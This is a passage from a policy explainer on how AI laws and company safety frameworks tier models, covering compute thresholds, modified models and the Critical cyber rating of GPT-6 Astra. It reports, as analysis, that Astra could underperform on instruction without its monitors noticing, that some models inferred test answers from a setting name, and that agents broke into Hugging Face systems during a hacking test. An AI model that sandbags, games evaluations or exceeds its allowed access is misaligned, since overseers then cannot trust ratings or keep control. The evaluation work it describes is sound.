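The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which was final by August, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities have a final deadline for the systems they use. A company that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore avoid the rules for years by not significantly changing its design, even if the tool has serious faults.

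### When a user takes on the provider's duties

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. It becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, and takes on all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system, makes a "substantial modification" to it, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A new use can make an AI system high-risk without any change to its software. If a bank starts using a general office assistant to decide which customers are creditworthy, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider normally has to give the bank the information needed to comply, unless the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A similar statement protects an American exporter less, because a clause forbidding weapons use doesn't help a seller who knows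 that the buyer plans to ignore it.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect whether the system still meets those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The system then needs a new assessment. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself, much as exporters classify their own products.

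Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider decided on them in advance, covered them in the first assessment and described them in the technical documents. For example, the provider of a hiring tool could plan to retrain it every three months on new applications, and set limits on how far its accuracy may fall or differ between groups of applicants. Retraining within those limits needs no new assessment. If the provider later has the tool score applicants' social media posts as well, that change is outside the plan, and the provider has to work out whether the tool still meets the requirements.

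This is more useful than the US fix-or-enhancement test for software updates because it lets a provider improve a system without starting again each time. But it works only for changes the provider can foresee, and a provider can hardly plan for a scaffold that someone else invents a year later.

### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

One argument against these rules is that companies can adapt a model in whichever way carries fewer duties. A company that wants a model to behave differently can fine-tune it, or leave the weights alone and write detailed instructions and examples into the prompt. If the law treats fine-tuning as a modification and prompting as ordinary use, a cautious company will choose prompting even where fine-tuning would give a safer or more accurate result. Regulators would then see fewer modified systems, although the systems people use might have changed just as much.

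The argument is weak where the purpose changes, because the bank in the example becomes a provider whether it fine-tunes the assistant on old loan files or simply tells it how to judge applicants. The argument is stronger for a system that is already high-risk and keeps the same purpose. The definition of a substantial modification covers any change to the system and doesn't mention weights, so new standing instructions could count. But a company that changes only the instructions can more easily claim that it was using the system as the provider intended, and an outsider would have trouble showing otherwise, since a prompt may leave no trace outside the company's own records. The argument is stronger still for the rules on general-purpose models, because regulators look at training compute and prompting uses none.

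### Who is in a position to know

Controls on use can apply to a harmless-looking item when its user is dangerous, and they can cover a new use without officials first having to rewrite a technical entry. Testing the bank's office assistant would not show that the bank had started using it to judge loans.

But somebody has to know how the item is used, including after the sale. The bank knows what it does with its assistant, so the AI Act sensibly puts the duty on the bank. A chip exporter is less able to know the use, which is presumably why the November rule also puts duties on the data centre. Among AI developers, only those that host their own models have much chance of learning how they are used.

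The AI Act also relies heavily on what companies say a system is for. That works for employers and banks, which can be located, are audited and have a reason to obey the law. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack won't declare an intended purpose, and the developer may see only a few innocent-looking questions. For uses like that, regulators also need to know what the model can do.

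## Legal tests that place an AI model in a tier, and how they treat modified models

Most laws that sort general-purpose AI models into tiers start from training compute, which the developer can estimate before the model exists, rather than from a direct measure of what the model can do. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the abandoned US export control on model weights all work this way. China's draft export list of October 2026 combines a compute threshold with two other tests, and a US executive order of June 2026 relies on a secret test of hacking ability. These rules can differ considerably on whether a model's tier changes when someone modifies it after release.

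### What puts a model in a tier

For an ordinary large language model, developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens in the training data)

The parameters are mostly the model's weights. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

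| Rule | What puts a model in the tier | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US list entry ECCN 4E091 | Unpublished weights and at least 10²⁶ operations | Rescinded in November 2026, never enforced |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
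| China's draft export list | At least 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Draft, but exporters must already register |
| US Executive Order 14409 | A classified test of cyber ability | In force, but voluntary for developers |

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The model's provider must test it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its benchmark results, the tools it can use and how many people use it.

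California calls a model above its threshold a "frontier model". Any developer of one must publish basic information about it, and a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. A smaller company therefore has fewer duties for the same model. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 replaced most of its definitions with ones modelled on California's.

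The US export control was stricter, because a company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. Officials wanted worldwide coverage because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can send it anywhere instantly, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). The main exception was for companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries, provided they stored the weights securely. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) adds that the rule exempted these companies' permanent foreign employees. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic at first had no such exception.

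Entry 4E091 did not cover published weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* points out that it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that these exemptions made the control largely symbolic, and puts the threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. But a threshold set above existing models gives companies time to prepare. The exemption for weaker closed models was also sound, because a more powerful open-weight model was already available abroad.

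China's draft has the widest set of tests. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export list, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates the main entries. A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of the three tests in the table. It would meet the third if it ranked in the global top ten on "mainstream public evaluations" at the time of export.

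The test based on parameters can catch models that a compute threshold misses. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the compute formula counts only those. A model that has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and learns from 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is below even the EU threshold, but China would restrict the model if the ministries count all its parameters.

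The draft is also clearer than the American letter about what the government wants to control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces. It also excludes websites, apps and small versions that run on a user's device. A Chinese company could therefore sell answers from a restricted model to customers in Brazil without a licence, but would need one to install the model on a Brazilian customer's servers. If the company ran the model on its own cloud servers in Brazil, it could get easier treatment, such as automatic licensing.

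Some technologies would be banned from export altogether. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and behind agents that serve national defence or core government work. These bans would depend on a model's training data or purpose, so even a small model could be covered.

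Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, classifies models by their cyber abilities rather than by compute. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, explain that it gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of these abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the designation after consulting other officials. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, which would start with trusted partners. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know the benchmark's tasks or the qualifying score.

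A secret benchmark makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well or badly on the test. But the developer can't work out in advance how officials will classify its model.

### When a modified model counts

If the original developer does the extra training, the compute-based laws add the compute used to the model's total. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat all the provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. California's definition counts compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes.

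California also requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, so the developer has to judge whether a change such as a new set of tools or a weaker safeguard qualifies.

Deciding how to treat a modified model is harder when another company made the changes. Under the EU guidelines, that company normally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 2 × 10²⁵. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the limit at first. The fine-tuning in the survey by Davidson and colleagues typically used less than 1 per cent of the original compute, which for this model would be less than 6 × 10²³ operations.

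If the modifying company does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, however large the original model was.

The US export rule had a similar clause for closed models that companies derived from open ones. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control applied if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. The extra training exceeds 25 per cent of the total exactly when it exceeds a third of the operations used to train the open model, so the American percentage and the European fraction set the same threshold.

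The other American figure, 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, made no practical difference. It is a quarter of 10²⁶, so for any model large enough to fall under the entry, 25 per cent of the total was at least as high. Suppose a company took an open model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and privately added 3 × 10²⁵. Its share of the new total, 1.5 × 10²⁶, would be 20 per cent, so its model would stay outside the control. If it added 5 × 10²⁵, its share would be about 29 per cent and it would need a licence to export the weights.

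The two rules could give different results if several companies modified a model in turn. Suppose one company adds 30 per cent to a model's training compute, and a second company then adds 30 per cent to the result. If each compares its own work with the model it received, neither reaches the EU's one-third limit. The American clause counted all the training added to the original open-weight model. Together, the two companies would have contributed about 41 per cent of the final total, so the clause would have covered the second company's model if it was large enough.

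A company could not remove a model from the American control by modifying it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* covered closed weights that companies produced abroad with controlled chips, including weights that had been further trained or modified after training. King & Spalding mention fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Without this provision, a company could have made a slightly worse copy of a controlled model and argued that it was a new, uncontrolled item. Gibson Dunn doubted that officials could enforce the rule against developers outside the United States, many of whom might never have heard of it.

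California's law is less likely to apply to companies that modify another developer's model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company that uses 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune another developer's model probably doesn't qualify, even if that takes the model's combined total above the threshold.

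The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. This would have included some small models that are far below any compute threshold because the expensive training went into the frontier model.

China's test applies to the model as exported, so fine-tuning could make a model restricted by raising its ranking, even if the training used little compute. The ministries also propose a separate entry for advanced agents, with thresholds of 20 steps in breaking down a task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools. No other published threshold in these rules measures scaffolding directly.

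The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases are not exempt, though they could get automatic licences. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a public Chinese model that a company privately fine-tunes and then exports, because the original model is exempt but the new weights have never been public.

### Who can contest the result

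In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. For example, it could try to show that the model performs far below the best models despite having used a lot of compute. The provider has to prove this, and the model stays in the tier if the Commission rejects the argument.

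If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment. The request must give detailed and objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The provider can also challenge Commission decisions in the EU courts.

The EU also lets outsiders argue that a model's tier is too low. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a formal alert, and the Commission can then designate the model for a higher tier. Companies that build products on a model can complain if they think its provider is breaking the rules. American export law has no equivalent of the panel.

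For 4E091, a company could have asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for a classification ruling and appealed within the department, but it would have had little chance of getting a court to review the result. California has no procedure for asking officials to classify a model. Each developer decides whether the law applies to it, and the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law for up to $1 million per violation. A dispute about the compute count would therefore reach a judge only after an alleged violation. A rival company that suspects a miscount can tell the attorney general but can't demand a decision.

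China's technology trade regulations let exporters request an administrative review of a licensing or registration decision, or sue. To dispute a ranking, an exporter would first need to know which evaluations the ministries had used. A developer might rank ninth on a coding leaderboard and fifteenth on a science one, and the term "mainstream" doesn't specify which leaderboard counts.

A developer would have trouble contesting a designation under Executive Order 14409 because the evidence is classified. The developer can decline to take part, since the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licensing system. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that decline may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic ten days after the order showed that officials had other powers they could use.

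### How the tests themselves change

The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold and add benchmarks without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change, although better algorithms could justify a lower threshold and more efficient hardware a higher one.

Gibson Dunn expected the Bureau of Industry and Security to raise the 4E091 threshold over time, as it had done with computer limits. The bureau could have done this by amending its own regulations. The exemption for weaker closed models would also have loosened the control automatically each time someone published a stronger open-weight model. But to apply the exemption, companies and officials would have needed to agree on which open model was the most powerful and which tasks to judge that by.

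California and New York both set their thresholds in statute, so changing them requires legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute meets these criteria better than most tests of ability do.

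China's ministries can revise their list themselves. The Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2025), reported that they first issued it in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025. The gaps between revisions have become much shorter. In the 2025 revision, the ministries deleted three entries, added one on battery materials and changed another, after consulting industry, academics and the public. The October 2026 draft is much larger.

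Part of the draft also took effect before officials had finished it. Since the day it was published, companies have had to register before exporting a technology on the proposed list. Officials can use registration to see who is exporting what, though it is not a licence. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If the Bureau of Industry and Security had required registration during its own long delays, it would at least have known what companies were exporting.

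Officials never need to update the threshold in the top-ten test, because a model drops out of the tier when ten better models appear. The test resembles the proposal to tie US computer controls to the list of the world's 500 fastest machines. However, a ranking shows only how a model compares with others. The test would restrict ten models even if none could help someone attack a power grid, and only ten if 30 could.

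The agencies can update the US cyber benchmark at any time, possibly without anyone outside knowing. Models' hacking ability has been improving quickly, so it helps that officials can revise the test at once. But two developers with equally capable models could get different treatment a few months apart without ever learning why.

### One model under all six rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. It then fine-tunes the model with another 1 × 10²⁵, for a total of 7 × 10²⁵, and adds new scaffolding, which takes no training. The company earns more than $500 million a year, keeps the weights private and sells access to the model in Europe.

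The Chinese export rules would apply only to a model exported from China, so for that row we assume the company wants to export the model from China and install it on a foreign customer's servers. The model has 500 billion parameters and ranks fourteenth in the world when the company finishes the original training. The new scaffolding divides tasks into 25 steps, runs up to 80 agents at once and gives them 250 tools.

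| Rule | After training | After fine-tuning | After new scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091, as written | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Still systemic risk, as the same model | No change |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| China's draft | Not restricted | Restricted if it enters the top ten | Agent system restricted under a separate entry |
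| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on the secret test | Could change if officials test it again | Could change if they test it with the scaffolding |

The fine-tuning in this example uses as much compute as the EU threshold, enough to train a model of the original's size on about 3.3 trillion more tokens. It still does not change any compute-based classification, because the model was already above the EU threshold and stays below all the others.

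If a different company does the fine-tuning, the EU result depends on whether that company knows or can estimate the original model's compute. If it can, the limit is a third of that figure. The company has used a sixth, so it doesn't become the provider of a new model. Otherwise, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The company has used 1 × 10²⁵, about three times that, so it takes on a provider's duties. Identical work on the same model can therefore bring more duties for a company with less information. This gives modifiers a good reason to ask the original developer for its compute figure, but the developer may regard the figure as a trade secret.

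A larger starting model would change the other results. If the original training took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the same fine-tuning by the original developer would raise the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶. The model would then be a frontier model in California and New York, exceed China's compute threshold and fall under 4E091 as written, even if the fine-tuning added the same skills as before.

The scaffolding uses no training compute, so it can't move a model across any compute threshold, however much it improves the results. It could affect the Chinese ranking if the public evaluations let developers choose their own scaffold. NSA officials could include good scaffolding in their test, but they would have to test the model again when someone invented better scaffolding. The European Commission can consider a model's tools when designating it, but the model in the example is already in the highest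 EU tier.

### Compute as a first filter

People can support compute thresholds without believing that compute measures danger. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance, according to Gibson Dunn. Among models that developers train from scratch with similar methods, those trained with far more compute are usually more capable. Compute can therefore be useful for deciding which models to put through expensive tests, even if it is too crude for deciding what should happen to them afterwards.

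Regulators would also find it hard to start with a capability test, because someone has to train the model first, and by then its weights may already be worth stealing. A poor test result also wouldn't prove that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer can instead calculate training compute from its plans, and an inspector can check the claim against the number of chips, how long they ran and how much electricity they used. Small companies nowhere near the compute threshold don't need to hire anyone to find out whether the law applies to them.

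A first filter should let some harmless models through to the next stage, because an official can still clear them later. The EU's design suits this purpose fairly well because its threshold is low, a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the tier, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that the threshold missed. California's higher threshold burdens fewer companies, but a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations stays out of the tier however capable it is. Executive Order 14409 would cover a small model that was very good at hacking, but not one whose only dangerous skill was in biology.

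The case for using compute as a test is much weaker for modifications. A model's total training compute gives some indication of its general ability, but the compute spent on modifying it reveals little about the effect of the change. Toolformer, for example, improved far more on some tests than its small amount of fine-tuning compute would suggest. Under the EU guidelines, a company that spends half the original compute teaching a model Icelandic and Welsh becomes a provider. Someone who removes an open-weight model's safeguards doesn't, because this takes far less compute than the one-third limit.

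## When AI companies re-test and re-tier their own models

Training compute can bring a model under a law, but the precautions for that model depend mostly on the developer's own tests. The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do when a model crosses one. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must maintain one. But the company still writes the thresholds, chooses the tests and rates the model.

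### What prompts a new assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage, and one concerns automated research. None specifically covers hacking, the Fable 5 ability that worried officials. OpenAI rates its models in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a "High" model is one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" model could open new routes.

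The first frameworks set fixed triggers for re-testing models. Anthropic repeated its tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or three months of improvements made after training. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

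Fixed deadlines could make the tests worse. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests left out basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It extended the interval between rounds to six months so its teams would not have to rush. It has since dropped the compute trigger and now publishes a Risk Report on all its released models every three to six months.

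| Developer and version | What prompts an assessment | Who decides | Who can object | Can a model move down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Three to six months passing; release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly greater risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff can comment; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports | No set procedure |
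| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A new frontier model; a much more capable agent; a major change in deployment, such as allowing fine-tuning; an unexpected jump in an updated model's ability | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | The board can reverse a decision | No set procedure |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | First release of a frontier model; a later version with meaningful new abilities or much better performance | Internal review councils | Nobody named outside the councils | No set procedure |
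| Microsoft, first version (February 2025) | Set stages: during pretraining, after it and before release | Executives responsible for AI governance | Staff can report concerns; the board has oversight | Yes, if safeguards reduce the risk |

Google DeepMind and Microsoft both amended their frameworks in 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside management that helps oversee the company. The trust and the board must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the same danger anyway.

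Microsoft's models can move to a lower risk tier because the company rates them with their safeguards in place. This gives Microsoft a reason to tighten safeguards, but a new jailbreak could make a rating too low.

These triggers mostly depend on what the developer does. If an outsider built a much better scaffold for an existing Claude model, Anthropic's policy would not require a new analysis before the next Risk Report, which could be six months away. OpenAI's framework deals better with the company's own new products. For example, OpenAI released always-on agents called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra. On 29 September 2026, it added an appendix about them to the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a release.

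### Two studies of the frameworks

In 2025 the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

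One criterion was how a company accounts for improvements made to a model after training, and even a promise to test with an attacker's likely tools scored low. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than that. Scoring vague promises takes judgement, so another team might have given different scores. Several of the frameworks have also changed since they were scored.

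In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied those changes by collecting every available public version of the 12 companies' frameworks and tracing 710 commitments across 12 revisions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Companies published accounts of what had changed for eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. They did not identify 252 of these changes, or 64 per cent. For 134 of them, the companies mentioned the general type of commitment but not the direction or substance of the change. They left out the other 118 altogether. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

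Across all 12 revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies did not point out 70 per cent of these changes, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research, for instance, used to give "2x" the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The newer wording refers only to "historical rates", which makes it harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold, although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

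Claude models did much of the coding for the study, which includes Claude's developer, Anthropic, among its companies. No person coded the changes independently of Zhu. The models often disagreed about whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part, but the main results changed by only a few percentage points when Zhu tried different models as coders.

California already requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. A general explanation can satisfy that duty, so Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. Anthropic comes closest to this and has published marked-up copies for five revisions. It did not publish one for its largest revision, version 3.0 of February 2026, and its account of that revision did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

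### Changing the tier or changing what it requires

A company can loosen the rules for a model without changing its rating, much as the United States eased licensing for some AI chips in January 2026 without reclassifying them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* loosened rules in this way. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could release a model that had crossed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and retesting it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time.

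Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though it may pause in others. It argues that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky's point answers the charge that the company broke its own rules, but it doesn't help people who took the old commitments as firm.

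A company can also move the threshold itself. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate entry-level AI research, which was a threshold in its policy at the time. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy came out two weeks later, and the current version has no threshold at that level. The threshold is now reached only if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress.

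Anthropic has revised that second test twice. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic made clear that the test refers to the overall pace of progress. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while other obstacles halved it, the pace would stay the same and no model would cross the threshold.

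### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, after a few days of test results on an unreleased model called Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help.
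- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Before it was certain, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. The company was already more cautious because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of the company's latest models while it secured its research systems.

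Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can release a High model once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not specified what those safeguards would be. The company therefore had to work many of them out in August 2026, when it already had the model. The safeguards were expensive: monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered. OpenAI also said it would extend the framework.

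OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

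OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. The security company Irregular found a similar improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges involving real systems rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for Astra, though neither model solved any in the hardest group.

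This evidence is strong on finding and exploiting new flaws, but it covers only a few kinds of software, while the first condition refers to "many" systems. Later evidence from the UK's AISI bears more directly on the second condition. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's design had gone through a security review, and nobody had deliberately built in a way to break into it.

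GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 17 November, succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

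AISI's blog post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) concludes that the test results support the Critical rating for both models. It puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which suits a rating of what the models can do but means the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them.

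AISI published its results three months after OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The results confirmed OpenAI's ratings but did not prompt them. A new version can also get a different rating in only one area. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol below High. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity.

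### Biology ratings for Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has a lower and a higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having crossed this lower threshold. Anthropic gives such models a set of protections called ASL-3, which includes classifiers and stronger security against theft.

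The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026, and in November judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

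Nobody can safely test this ability by having a team build the weapon, so companies rely on less dangerous tasks that need some of the same skills. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how indirect this evidence can be. OpenAI chose provisional scores that might indicate Critical ability in biology, three of them with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four tests:

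| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Score that might indicate Critical ability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells would assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' cells three bat coronaviruses could enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria would evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

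OpenAI says these scores are hard to set and expects to change them. It also retired an older biology test after reading how its models had solved it. Some interim versions had inferred from the name of a software setting, which included "single_true", that each question had exactly one correct answer.

A model may score below its full ability because testers failed to bring that ability out, or because the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported that the model does this unprompted, but the result makes a rating less certain if it depends on a model failing a test.

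### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators have usually had only a short time to test versions of the model that the company selected. The nonprofit SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no clear jump in biological ability. But when OpenAI switched off the separate filters, an early version rarely refused requests for help in getting past screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. SecureBio's work improved the safeguards but gave OpenAI no obvious reason to change the rating.

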